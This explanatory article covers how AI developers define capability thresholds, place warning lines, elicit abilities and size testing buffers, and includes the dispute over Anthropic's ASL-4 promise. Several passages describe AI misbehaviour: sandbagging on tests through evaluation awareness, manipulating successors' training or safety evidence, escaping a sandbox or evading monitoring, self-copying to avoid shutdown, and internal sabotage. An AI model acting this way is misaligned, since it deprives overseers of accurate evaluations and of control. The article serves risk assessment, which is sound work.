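# Warning signs for the next capability level: how AI developers define and test for them before training gets there

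## Safety frameworks, capability levels and why the warning must come early

A **safety framework** is a published policy in which an AI developer links what its models can do to the safeguards it will apply. Anthropic (which builds Claude) calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI (ChatGPT) the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind (Gemini) the Frontier Safety Framework. All three deal only with extreme harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

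The developers wrote these policies for models that did not exist yet. Anthropic (2023) borrowed the idea of graded levels in its first version from the United States government's biosafety standards, but noted that the higher AI levels cover systems nobody has built, whereas the strictest biosafety levels cover pathogens that exist today. A developer therefore has to describe an ability in advance and then look for signs of it in models that still lack it.

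### The if-then rule

Every framework contains a conditional promise, which Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) states in general form: if a model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or development if it needs more time to implement them. For example, if a model could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, the developer must ensure that consumers can't easily get that help from it.

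People who disagree about how near the danger is can still agree on such an if-then rule. Those who expect dangerous models soon will expect the safeguards soon too, while those who doubt that such models will ever arrive only have to accept some testing. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) makes the same argument, on the condition that the evaluations are sufficiently accurate. If the tests miss a dangerous ability, the developer won't know that the safeguards are needed and won't put them in place.

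Developers could tie their safeguards to training computation or to estimated risk instead of to capabilities. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung compared these options in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024). Training computation is easy to measure early, and the European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations to single out models for stricter duties, but computation is a very imperfect proxy for danger. A limit on risk itself would be more principled. American aviation rules set such a limit, under which the probability of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Nobody can yet estimate the risks of AI as reliably. Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies decide how much risk they would accept, use that to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those thresholds for their decisions.

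### One example, from the warning line to the threshold

A person with enough expertise in biology could probably make a biological weapon today, as METR noted. A developer might fear that its models could supply the same expertise to people who lack the training.

A **capability threshold** is a stated ability that calls for stronger safeguards once a model has it. The developer in the example sets its threshold at a model that can guide a person with an undergraduate science degree through making and releasing a known pathogen. Real thresholds are similar. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets one at models that significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. OpenAI's High threshold applies to models that give novices meaningful help in creating known threats, beyond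 what the tools of 2021 offered.

Each company also has a higher threshold. Anthropic's applies to a model that could replace the world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need to recruit to develop a novel weapon. OpenAI's, called Critical, applies to a model that enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or that can fully engineer a biological threat without human intervention, given access to the equipment.

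The **next level** in a risk area is the lowest threshold that, in the developer's judgement, none of its models has reached. It rises as the models improve. If a developer's best model gives novices little help, its next level in biology is the novice threshold. A developer that already has safeguards for that threshold, as Anthropic has had since May 2025, must look to the one above.

No one can test for the threshold directly, because that would mean giving untrained people a model and a laboratory, asking them to make and release a pathogen, and comparing their success with that of a group without the model. Developers use substitutes instead. A **warning test** is an evaluation that should show a model approaching the next level while it is still below it. In the example, virologists write 100 questions about laboratory procedures that have gone wrong, and the model has to find the fault.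 A model could hardly coach a novice without being able to answer these questions, but that ability might not be enough, because coaching also means noticing mistakes that the novice does not report.

The **warning line** is the result at which the developer must act, here 60 correct answers. Google DeepMind calls this an "alert threshold". OpenAI's nearest equivalent, the "indicative threshold", is slightly different. OpenAI sets it beforehand as the score at which a model may already have reached the capability threshold.

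The **safety buffer** is the gap between the line and the threshold, which developers measure in time or in effective compute. **Effective compute** is training computation adjusted for better algorithms, so that models trained in different ways can be compared on one scale. If a developer triples the computation and finds methods that are three times as efficient, effective compute grows ninefold. In 2023 Anthropic aimed for a sixfold buffer, so a ninefold increase without a test along the way could take a model from just below the line to past the threshold.

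All of this assumes that the score reflects what the model can do. A model may fail the 100 questions because it has learned to refuse questions about pathogens, or because the testers gave it no search tool and only one attempt. **Elicitation** means getting a model to show its full ability in a test, through prompting, tools, repeated attempts or further training. OpenAI tests versions of its models that rarely refuse, and still treats the result as a lower bound on what people may later elicit.

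A model might also do badly on a test on purpose, which is called **sandbagging**. To do badly only in tests, it would need some **evaluation awareness**, or recognition that it is being tested rather than used normally. Anthropic wrote in its first policy that a misaligned model (one with goals its developer did not intend) at the policy's fourth level could be aware enough to conceal its capabilities under certain testing regimes.

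Suppose the model in the example gets 25 answers right after serious elicitation, and the testers find no sign of sandbagging. The developer can then make a **rule-out**, a judgement, with stated evidence, that the model has not reached the threshold. If the model instead gets 90 right, the developer cannot conclude that the model could coach a novice, because the questions are easier than the real task, but it no longer has evidence that the model could not. If the developer applies the safeguards anyway, it makes a **precautionary designation**, treating the model as having reached the threshold because it cannot rule this out.

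Anthropic (2026) described being in this position with biology. Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly. The company also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and stronger models are available before such studies end. It put the safeguards in place without knowing for certain whether its models had passed the threshold.

### Why a test just before release comes too late

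Testing a finished model before selling it is early enough to stop a customer from getting help with a pathogen, but it may be too late to prevent harms that can begin before the sale. Anthropic built its 2023 policy around this difference. **Deployment risks** arise from active use of a model, whether by customers or by the company's own staff. **Containment risks** arise from merely possessing it. For example, a thief might take the model and use it to make weapons, or the model might escape during internal use. Under the policy, deployment measures governed when Anthropic could use a model, and containment measures governed when it could train one or continue training it.

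The risk of theft shows most clearly why training matters. Anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, has the model without the developer's monitoring and can remove its refusals with some further training. Anthropic thought this would almost certainly cost less than 1% as much as the original training. It therefore judged a model by its underlying knowledge at any stage of training, even before the model had learned to refuse anything. For biological weapons, METR concluded that a developer needs strong information security before it is safe to build the model at all.

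A developer's staff use a model before customers do, often through tools with fewer restrictions. METR said that staff, like other users, must be unable to get the model's help with a bioweapon, and that a developer that can't ensure this should not deploy the model even internally. For models that can automate AI research, Anthropic now recommends that all AI developers adopt internal controls strong enough to restrain their own chief executives.

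A model could also cause harm inside the company before release, even if no person there means harm. If a developer relies heavily on a model for its own work, the model may have the opportunity to manipulate the training of its successors or the evidence about their safety. Anthropic lists this among its main threats. OpenAI has a related concern that a model skilled at hacking could get past its monitoring, or out of its sandbox (the closed environment in which it runs), and compromise the company's ability to track and reduce every other risk.

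Developers also need lead time, because one that discovers an ability on the day it appears may have no safeguards ready. In September 2023 Anthropic expected its third-level safeguards to take substantial effort, investment and planning. It activated them twenty months later, in May 2025. At higher levels, a company's own effort may not be enough. Anthropic cites a report from the research institute RAND that describes its strictest standard for protecting model weights as "currently not possible" and likely to require help from the national security community.

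The importance of these arguments depends on the threshold. In May 2025, Anthropic concluded that the danger of novices making chemical or biological weapons came from large numbers of people having access to a model without safeguards. It thought this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats a model's safeguards across the board, than through theft. It also dropped sophisticated insiders from the attackers that its security standard had to stop. METR's 2023 illustration had set a stricter security standard. In the same revision, Anthropic said the danger from automated AI research came mainly from AI systems committing sabotage inside the company, which hardly depends on whether a model is released.

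OpenAI requires security controls during development for a model at High in biology, but requires safeguards against misuse only before external deployment. At Critical, it requires safeguards during development whether or not it plans to release the model. The thresholds that most need an early warning are therefore largely ones that models have not yet reached.

### Where the frameworks came from

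The idea took shape at ARC Evals, a research group that tested models for dangerous abilities and has since become METR. In September 2023 METR published an outline of what a responsible scaling policy should contain: the limits beyond which further scaling would be unsafe, the protections a developer needs, the procedures for catching early signs, the response if a model passes the limits, and how outsiders can check that the developer keeps its word. Anthropic's policy, in force from 19 September, had appeared a few days earlier. ARC Evals helped write it, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely*. Anthropic defined only the first three levels and promised to define the fourth before training a model at the third.

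OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* followed on 18 December 2023. OpenAI graded models as low, medium, high or critical in four categories of risk. According to the Carnegie Endowment, OpenAI would deploy only models that scored medium or below with safeguards in place, and would continue developing only those that scored high or below.

Google DeepMind published its framework on 17 May 2024. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) described "Critical Capability Levels" in autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research, and "early warning evaluations" that the company would run often enough to get notice before a model reached one of these levels. As the Carnegie Endowment pointed out, the first version did not specify which safeguards applied to each level, so the levels were more definite than the responses to them. All three companies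 promised in some form to hold back development or release when safeguards were not ready.

At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, 16 companies committed to define thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate mitigation. Koessler and colleagues report that under the commitment's wording, companies could base these thresholds on capabilities, estimates of risk or other factors. Governments have since begun to require such safety frameworks from the largest developers; Anthropic names California, New York and the European Union.

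### The order of the work

For each next level, the developer has five things to do.

1. Define the level. The developer traces how a model could contribute to the harm and states the least ability that would let it do so.
2. Place the warning line. This means choosing how much further progress, or how many months, should separate the first alarm from the threshold, and testing often enough that no model jumps the gap unnoticed.
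3. Build the tests. Quick automated tests usually come first, and slower studies with experts or laboratory volunteers take up the cases that the quick tests leave open.
4. Check for concealment. Before anyone relies on a low score, the testers look for sandbagging. If they cannot find a way to overcome it, OpenAI's answer is to assume a conservative upper bound on the model's ability.
5. Decide. Named people weigh the evidence, choose between a rule-out, a precautionary designation and more testing, and settle whether training may go on. At OpenAI a Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and the company's leadership decides; at Anthropic the decision lies with the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer.

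## Writing the definition of the next level before any model reaches it

If a developer defines a dangerous ability only after a model has shown it, the developer already has a finished model and a commercial reason to find it acceptable. Defining the next level earlier avoids this, but the developer then has to describe something no model can do yet. Developers usually start from the harm and work backwards to the ability.

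### From a harm to a threshold

Anthropic set out the steps in an appendix to its 2023 policy. The developer first writes **threat models**, which are precise accounts of who might carry out an attack, their goal, method and target, and the attack's likelihood and consequences. For the most serious threats, it then identifies the abilities a model could plausibly supply that would make the risk unacceptable. Finally, it looks for measurable signs that a model has such an ability or will have it after further scaling. Dragan and colleagues described nearly the same method at Google DeepMind in 2024. The company studies the paths by which a model could cause severe harm, then determines the minimum ability a model would need to play a role in one of them.

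The procedure has four steps.

1. Choose a harm and say how large it has to be. In 2023 Anthropic chose thousands of deaths, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that a model directly caused and that would not have occurred without it.
2. Map the paths to the harm. In its October 2024 policy, Anthropic required a map of the likely actors, their routes of attack, the points at which they would need a model's help, and the types of harm. It also required a case that no threat left off the map carried substantial risk.
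3. Find the step that now stops most actors.
4. State the least ability that would remove that step.

The third step largely determines what the developer will later test. A group that wants to attack people with a pathogen needs money, materials, a place to work, practical skill, and knowledge of what to make and how to spread it. A model that knows more biology could remove the main obstacle if most groups lack expertise, but it changes little if what stops them is a lack of money. A developer that picks the wrong obstacle will set a threshold for the wrong ability, and good test results will then be falsely reassuring.

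In the fourth step, the developer has to avoid requiring too much ability, because a model may then become dangerous before it meets the definition. Requiring too little is also an error, because the definition will then cover harmless models, and the developer will put expensive safeguards on them and refuse legitimate users unnecessarily.

A claim that a model "helps" attackers also needs a point of comparison. In 2024 Anthropic compared what attackers could achieve with full access to the model and with only the online resources available in 2023. Anthropic assumed the attackers had funding and up to a year, but no specialist expertise at the start. Without a fixed date, each new model would raise the baseline for its successor, and small increases in danger could add up to a large one without any of them looking significant.

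Anthropic had also excluded other companies' language models from the baseline, because otherwise every developer could excuse its own model by pointing to the others. It allowed a model to move down a level if defences improved or the dangerous information became easier to find in other ways.

Each of these steps requires judgment. Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that experts disagreed about all of them, including which threats were real, which abilities mattered and how large an increase in risk was meaningful.

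### The two chemical and biological thresholds

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, from July 2026, has one threshold for known weapons and another for novel ones. Most of the detail of the novel-weapons threshold is in footnotes.

| | Non-novel weapons | Novel weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets the help | Individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science or engineering degree | A well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs from top-tier international programmes |
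| What the model must do | Significantly help them make or obtain the weapons and deploy them | Substitute for scarce expertise, so that the team can get from designing an agent to deploying it |
| Whom the team would otherwise need | Not stated | One of a small number of world-leading specialists ("e.g., hundreds") |
| Point of comparison | Not stated in this version | For example, a world with only the best AI models of 2023 |
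| Scale of harm | Serious potential for catastrophic damage | Consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

The threshold for known weapons follows fairly easily from the four steps. The harm is a catastrophic attack with an agent that already exists. Most people cannot carry out such an attack because they lack an expert's training. The minimum ability that would remove this obstacle is being able to significantly help someone with only a general scientific education.

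The word "significantly" is still vague because Anthropic does not say how much more often novices would have to succeed, or at which tasks. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that it was uncertain how to choose a specific threshold. It kept a list of particular capabilities that would lead it to strengthen its safeguards, treated the list as sensitive, and planned to share it with bodies such as government AI safety institutes and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. A definition can therefore be more precise inside the company than in public. There is a good reason for this, since a detailed list of dangerous abilities might help an attacker, but it means the public can't check whether a model has met the definition.

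For novel weapons, the obstacle is instead rare expertise. A team with millions of dollars and several recent PhDs already has equipment and ordinary competence, but Anthropic thinks the team lacks knowledge that only a few hundred people in the world have, and that it would struggle to recruit any of them. A model therefore reaches the threshold if it can take the place of one of these experts.

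The footnotes exclude some cases that the main text might seem to cover. A model that gives the team advice it could get from any competent biologist is below the threshold, because that expertise is not scarce. So is a model that helps to design a weapon that could not cause harm on the scale of a pandemic. To reach the threshold, the model must help the team get through design, validation, formulation and dissemination, but it needs to supply only what the team would otherwise need the specialist for.

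Even with the footnotes, someone has to judge whether a model "functionally substitutes" for an expert. The footnotes narrow that judgement, and they specify whom to recruit for a study and what kind of expert to compare the model with.

Anthropic's definition of this level has changed considerably. When Anthropic first added a higher threshold in this area, in March 2025, it described a model that could substantially raise the capabilities of moderately resourced state programmes. The company interpreted this as helping people with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists to approximate a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team. A model could meet that definition by substantially accelerating existing processes. Under the 2026 wording, a model that only made a capable team faster might not count, because it would not replace a scarce specialist. The 2026 thresholds also no longer cover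 radiological and nuclear weapons.

Anthropic revised the novel-weapons threshold again in May 2026, to "better track the threat model of concern". The new wording may well describe the danger better, but it could also be narrower, and outsiders have to compare the versions line by line to find out.

They also need to know which version they have. The newest version in Anthropic's changelog is 3.4, effective 8 July 2026. A web report of a "version 2.2" in October 2026 conflicts with this record, since Anthropic brought version 2.2 into force on 14 May 2025 and has issued five newer versions since.

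### General tiers and intermediate levels

OpenAI uses the same two tiers, High and Critical, for each category of risk it tracks. A model is High if it could amplify existing paths to severe harm, and Critical if it could open paths that have no precedent. In biology, the division is roughly the same as Anthropic's, between helping novices with known threats and helping experts with new ones. In cybersecurity, Critical includes a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

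General tiers give people a starting point for writing new definitions, and they let OpenAI attach one timing rule to each tier in every category. But they can't replace the detailed definitions. For example, a model might enable a novice to do what only a trained biologist could do before. OpenAI places this ability at High, but nobody could be sure of that from the general wording alone, because the path is new to the novice even though experts could already follow it.

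Anthropic moved away from general levels, arguing in 2025 that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". A model might be close to replacing a weapons specialist but far from replacing an AI researcher, so a single level for the whole model would overstate one danger or understate the other.

Google DeepMind defines its Critical Capability Levels separately for each area of risk. Each is meant to be the lowest level of ability at which a model could contribute to severe harm if the company took no measures against it. In April 2026 the company added Tracked Capability Levels below them. A lower tier lets a developer define and test for a level while the critical one is still distant, and practice making such decisions when a mistake would be less serious.

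Anthropic had earlier used a "checkpoint" in a similar way. If a model could not independently do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours, Anthropic considered it safe to conclude the model was below the threshold for automated AI research. Reaching the checkpoint did not by itself require stronger safeguards, but Anthropic then had to test for the full threshold. It also aimed to have met, or nearly met, its next security standard by the time a model reached the checkpoint. In 2026 Anthropic again thought it might be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds for automated research, with less demanding safeguards.

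An intermediate level helps only if models reach it before they gain the dangerous ability. If the lower level in biology is based on laboratory advice, a model could skip it unnoticed and reach the critical level another way, for instance by becoming very good at finding and combining published results.

### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

Koessler and colleagues recommend that developers derive capability thresholds from a limit on risk. A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows how a developer could do this and why it is hard.

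Suppose that N groups a year try to carry out a biological attack. Each has a probability p₀ of succeeding without the model and p₁ with it. The model then adds N × (p₁ − p₀) expected successful attacks a year. If 100 groups try, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of success without the model, and the developer will accept one additional successful attack per century (0.01 a year), then p₁ can be at most 2 in 10,000. The capability threshold would then be the ability to double a group's chance of success. If only 10 groups try, the chance can rise to 11 in 10,000, or 11 times what it was without the model, within the same limit on risk.

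The developer's decision therefore depends on N, which nobody knows to within a factor of ten, and on p₀, which is hardly better known. A capability threshold lets the developer avoid recalculating the risk for each model, but it still depends on assumptions about both quantities. Whoever decides that "significant" help is too much has made some guess about how many people would use it and how often they would succeed.

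Anthropic's current policy uses both ideas. It describes an ability that makes stronger safeguards necessary, but defines the recommended standard for those safeguards in terms of risk. For novel weapons, a developer should make a strong argument that using the product or stealing the model will not make attackers significantly more likely to cause this kind of catastrophe. The developer can cite its monitoring, the difficulty of jailbreaks and its security, none of which affects whether the model has the ability.

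### What a threshold needs before anyone can use it

OpenAI tracks a category of risk only if it can identify a plausible path to severe harm and measure the abilities involved. The harm must also be one that people could not have caused in the same way with the tools of 2021, and it must be immediate or impossible to remedy. The definition of a single threshold has to meet further conditions.

- It names the actor, the help the model gives, the point of comparison and the size of the harm. If one of these is missing, two evaluators can look at the same results and reach opposite conclusions in good faith.
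- It describes what the model could do without its safeguards. In 2024 Anthropic told its testers to assume that jailbreaks and theft were possible, and therefore to use models without the safety training that might hide an ability.
- Weaker models show some measurable sign of it. Nobody can prepare for an ability that gives no indication of its approach, so if the authors of the definition can't think of an easier task on the way to it, they should probably choose a different threshold.
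- It leaves time to act. The safeguards for a model that could replace a world-leading specialist include, in the recommendations of Anthropic, security roughly in line with RAND's fourth level, which a company can't install in the weeks between a test and a release.
- Someone other than the team that wants to release the model has to approve changes to it. At Anthropic the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with a role in the company's governance.

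The third and fourth conditions are hard to meet together, because a developer that looks further ahead has more time to prepare but knows less about what to measure. In 2023 Anthropic tried to solve this problem by promising to define the next level before any of its models reached it.

### The promise to define ASL-4

Anthropic's 2023 policy placed the models of the time at AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2) and defined the next level, ASL-3. Anthropic thought that if it tried to define all the later levels at once, the definitions would almost certainly become outdated. It therefore committed to defining ASL-4 evaluations before it first trained ASL-3 models, ASL-5 evaluations before it trained ASL-4 models, and so on.

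"Before we first train" meant before continuing training past the point at which a model triggered the ASL-3 evaluations, which Anthropic had designed to trigger slightly early. By that point, the company had to have defined ASL-4 capabilities and developed protocols for evaluating their warning signs. If a model came close to a level that was not yet defined, the company had to stop training until it had defined that level.

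Anthropic also published an early guess at the definition of ASL-4, which it expected to change. The level might apply to models that had become the main source of national security risk in a field such as biological weapons, that could copy themselves and avoid shutdown in the real world, or whose weights would greatly help a malicious AI programme.

In October 2024 Anthropic rewrote the policy so that "ASL" referred only to sets of safeguards, and no longer to models as well. The company was still working on the thresholds that would require ASL-4 safeguards. It promised to add them, and to assess any model that passed an ASL-3 threshold against them before deploying it. This moved the deadline from training to deployment. Anthropic also stopped specifying evaluations in advance, saying that predefined tests could miss new risks or be too conservative. It instead required an affirmative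 case that a model was far enough from each threshold. The changelog explained the change to evaluations but did not mention the promise about ASL-4.

On 31 March 2025 Anthropic added the threshold for state weapons programmes and split its threshold for AI research in two. It expected the weapons threshold to require ASL-4 safeguards, which it planned to explain "in a future update". In the changelog, the company said it was dropping its commitment to define the next level's evaluations because keeping it would add unnecessary complexity. It promised to reconsider the whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

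Version 2.2 followed on 14 May, and Anthropic again left the ASL-4 safeguards for later. That month it also released Claude Opus 4 and activated its ASL-3 safeguards for the first time.

### The dispute over whether Anthropic kept it

Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* said that Anthropic "may have abandoned one of its earliest promises" by releasing a model it classified as risky without first meeting its own requirements. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and pointed to the October 2024 revision.

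The word "quietly" was partly fair. Anthropic's public updates page mentions the new commitment to reconsider thresholds but not the one it replaced. However, the changelog inside the policy states the decision openly. After publication, Obsolete added that a marked-up copy linked from the updates page also discussed the change.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, rejected a similar charge as false, speaking for himself. He pointed out that the policy clearly specified higher thresholds for weapons (CBRN-4) and for AI research (AI R&D-4). He said Anthropic had tested Claude Opus 4 for both before release, found that it had reached neither, and reported the evaluations in the system card, a document about a model's testing that is published with the model.

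The weapons threshold supports his argument. Anthropic had published it before the release, and a developer can rule out an ability without having designed safeguards for it. His other example is weaker. The policy then in force required only ASL-3 security for AI R&D-4, together with an affirmative case about misaligned goals. The next threshold, AI R&D-5, required at least ASL-4 security.

Another defence was that Anthropic had perhaps not technically trained an ASL-3 model. In a discussion of *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader noted that Anthropic had called the ASL-3 measures "precautionary and provisional" and had not determined that Opus 4 had passed the threshold. But the 2023 deadline depended on the early-warning evaluations, which were supposed to trigger before a model reached ASL-3, and not on a firm finding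 that it had. It is impossible to tell from the published policies whether Opus 4 would have triggered those evaluations, because Anthropic had changed its approach to testing in the meantime.

Anthropic defined higher capabilities before it released the model, though outsiders can't tell whether it did so before training passed the point named in 2023. It had promised to define evaluations, but withdrew that promise less than two months before it would have mattered most. Anthropic explained that thresholds don't come in neat levels. That is a good reason to stop numbering them but a poor reason to stop defining tests for the next one, since the company could have made the same promise separately for weapons and for AI research.

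Some critics concluded more broadly that a commitment the company can revise whenever it likes only states its present intentions. Since the first version of the policy, Anthropic had reserved the right to revise it, and the company followed its own procedure when it did so. The revision was therefore not a breach, but it also confirms that outsiders could not have relied much on the promise.

When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it stopped defining future levels by lists of controls and ended its unconditional pledge to pause. It now uses ASLs only to describe safeguards for existing models. Anthropic states that it cannot give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold, or which safeguards will then be necessary. This is nearly the opposite of its 2023 promise, in which it expected to have such detail one level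 ahead.

### How precise the definition should be

Anthropic's experience partly supports both sides of the argument over precision. One of its 2023 definitions was very specific. A model would reach ASL-3 for autonomy if it passed half of a set of tasks that would each take a human expert about two to eight hours. The five placeholder tasks included adding an administration page to web software and secretly training another model to insult anyone who asked its birthday.

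This definition bound the company in a way that vaguer ones could not. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, it acknowledged that it had replaced the placeholder tasks without updating the policy, which could be read as requiring an update. It could make this admission only because the policy named the tasks. Anthropic thought the new tests were better, and they may have been.

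Anthropic also came to think that the definition measured the wrong thing. By October 2024 it had concluded that the abilities described did not require ASL-3 safeguards, and it reduced the threshold to a checkpoint. Keeping the original threshold would have meant spending money and effort on a danger it no longer believed in. Sceptics can reply that Anthropic was judging its own case, and that a rule is a weak constraint if the company can change it whenever it changes its mind. Both positions are reasonable, because a specific definition can be wrong and the developer has the most to gain from finding that it is.

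A broader definition is more likely to cover abilities that developers didn't foresee. In 2023 Anthropic warned that it could be hard to predict what a large collection of models working together would be able to do. A threshold set as a score on a test of one model would miss an ability that appeared only in a group, but one based on an outcome, such as a team completing a weapon without the specialist it would otherwise need, would include it.

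The drawbacks of a broad definition become apparent when a model gets close to meeting it. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that ruling out its threshold for automated research required assessments "more subjective than we would like". If the evidence is unclear and the definition is loose, people who want to release the model can adopt the more convenient reading without being dishonest. Anthropic recognises a version of this problem, noting that developers may have very different ideas of what a good risk assessment is, and concludes that third parties should ultimately judge whether the arguments are adequate.

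The choice is easier if the developer separates the threshold from the tests. The threshold can define the actor, the harm and the point of comparison precisely, as the footnotes to the novel-weapons threshold do, and those definitions can last for years. Tests go out of date within months, so a policy that names them will soon be wrong. But before each round of testing, the developer can write down which results would lead it to conclude that the model had crossed the threshold. In 2024 Anthropic planned to publish descriptions of such results where possible, in updates separate from the policy. A developer could also agree to judge each model by the definition in force when its training began.

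### What the European Union requires

Developers that operate in the European Union are no longer entirely free to decide whether to look ahead to the next capability level. The AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives them a recognised way to show that they comply. Signing the Code is voluntary, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it.

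The Code asks signatories to define tiers for each systemic risk they identify. The tiers must be measurable and refer to the model's capabilities, although a developer may add other measures such as risk estimates. The model must not yet have reached at least one of the tiers. A developer that finds tiers unsuitable for a particular risk may use other criteria to decide whether the risk is acceptable, but must justify them.

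Signatories must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. They can give the estimate as a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain their assumptions and uncertainties.

The first requirement resembles the promise that Anthropic had dropped a few months earlier. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define the evaluations for the next level, whereas the Code only requires signatories to define a measurable tier. A signatory could therefore comply with a good description of the next level and only a rough idea of how to test for it. Anthropic's own policy may not show how it complies, since Anthropic uses separate documents for legal requirements that differ from the policy or go beyond it.

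The ASL-4 promise included no such estimate of timing; its deadline depended on a test result. A developer that makes a forecast has to compare when it expects to reach the next tier with when it expects the safeguards to be ready. If the model is likely to come first, the developer knows this while it can still change its plans.

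## Choosing how early the warning must fire and how often to test

A developer tests its models only at intervals, and the models keep improving in between. In the earlier example, a model with 59 correct answers is one short of the warning line, so the developer can keep training it. By the next test, the model may have passed both the line and the capability threshold. The safety buffer must be wide enough to prevent this. Its size depends on how much a model can improve between tests and how long the safeguards take to build.

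Continuous testing would solve part of the problem, but Anthropic explained in 2023 why it is difficult. Companies train models in discrete sizes, and evaluating one halfway through takes effort. Serious evaluations are also slow, because testers will probably have to fine-tune the model (train it further for the task) first. A half-trained model may also do worse than its knowledge would allow, because it has not been through the later stages of training.

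### The developers' rules since 2023

Anthropic's first policy required tests for the next level after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run. It also required them every three months, to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. The company aimed for a sixfold buffer, and thought higher levels might need tests after every twofold increase.

OpenAI (2023) started with the twofold interval and added tests after any major algorithmic breakthrough, but did not say how large the buffer should be. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in May 2024, set the longest interval, a sixfold increase in effective compute or three months of fine-tuning progress. Google planned to design warning tests that a model would pass before it came within one interval of a critical level.

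All three companies have since loosened these rules. In October 2024 Anthropic kept the fourfold interval but extended the three months to six, because the shorter period had forced its teams to put frequent testing ahead of thorough testing and better methods. It dropped the sixfold buffer, saying that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to predict confidently the exact distance required. If a model was just below a threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer could limit the next increase to less than the usual fourfold until the safeguards were in place. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy again and now says it cannot specify its future evaluations in much detail.

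OpenAI removed its compute interval in April 2025. It now tests every frontier model before external release, and any internal agent that substantially advances the frontier. If its forecasts suggest that a model could pose a severe risk during development, it also picks a point in development to test it.

OpenAI (2026) said in May that this framework was still the foundation of its approach. By August the company was rewriting it, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) added a required safety review before a model moves from research to employee use, and another before it goes to customers.

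Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets no fixed testing interval either. Google assesses a new frontier model before its first external deployment, and later versions if they have become materially more capable and this could undermine its reasons for considering the risk acceptable. It may test more often, or move its alert thresholds, if progress is so fast that the buffer no longer looks adequate.

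| Policy | When the developer tests | Size of the buffer |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Every 4x in effective compute, and every three months | 6x |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | Every increase of more than 2x, and after a major breakthrough | Not stated |
| Google, May 2024 | Every 6x, and every three months of fine-tuning progress | 6x, or three months of fine-tuning |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | After 4x, or six months of improvements to finished models | Not stated |
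| OpenAI, April 2025 | Before each covered deployment, and during development if forecasts justify it | Not stated |
| Google, April 2026 | Before the first external deployment, and after material increases in capability | Not stated, but adjustable |

The newer rules suit companies that release improved models every few weeks. However, a company may already be using a model internally before it runs the pre-release test, and some of the harms described earlier can begin during that use. Google says it also checks models during development "as appropriate", which leaves the timing to its own judgement. OpenAI's review before internal use addresses this problem more directly, though a model can still improve a great deal during the research stage.

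### How large the buffer has to be

The size of the buffer follows from the worst case, in which a model only just misses the warning line. Four quantities matter:

- **k** is the factor by which effective compute grows between two tests.
- **e** is the value of later improvements to a finished model, such as better prompts and tools, expressed as a factor of effective compute.
- **g** is the factor by which the developer's effective compute grows in a year.
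- **L** is the time in years that the developer needs to put the safeguards in place.

Suppose a model is just below the line and has an effective compute of 1. The developer goes on training, and at the next test effective compute has reached k. The warning fires. People then find better ways of using the model, so that it performs like one with k × e. Meanwhile, the developer starts work on the safeguards but continues to train stronger models, and over L years effective compute grows by a further factor of g^L. When the safeguards are ready, the developer's best model could therefore be this far above the line:

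k × e × g^L

The buffer must be at least the increase in effective compute between tests, multiplied by the gain from later improvements and by the growth in effective compute while the safeguards are prepared. For example, if the developer tests at every fourfold increase, later improvements are worth a factor of 1.5, effective compute grows tenfold a year and the safeguards take half a year, the buffer must be at least 4 × 1.5 × 10^0.5, or about 19.

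A developer that stops training when the warning fires can leave out the last factor and needs a buffer of only 4 × 1.5 = 6. It still has to allow for later improvements, because customers, or a thief with a copy of the model, can keep finding better ways to use it.

These numbers are illustrative, but the result for a developer that stops matches Anthropic's original figures, a fourfold interval and a sixfold buffer. Anthropic made the buffer larger than the interval for a different reason, so that training could continue safely while it ran the evaluations. The buffer is 1.5 times the interval, and if effective compute grows tenfold a year, that extra margin lasts about nine weeks. It can run out much sooner within a single training run, because a run that has used computing power at a steady rate for 30 days reaches 1.5 times the computation after only 15 more.

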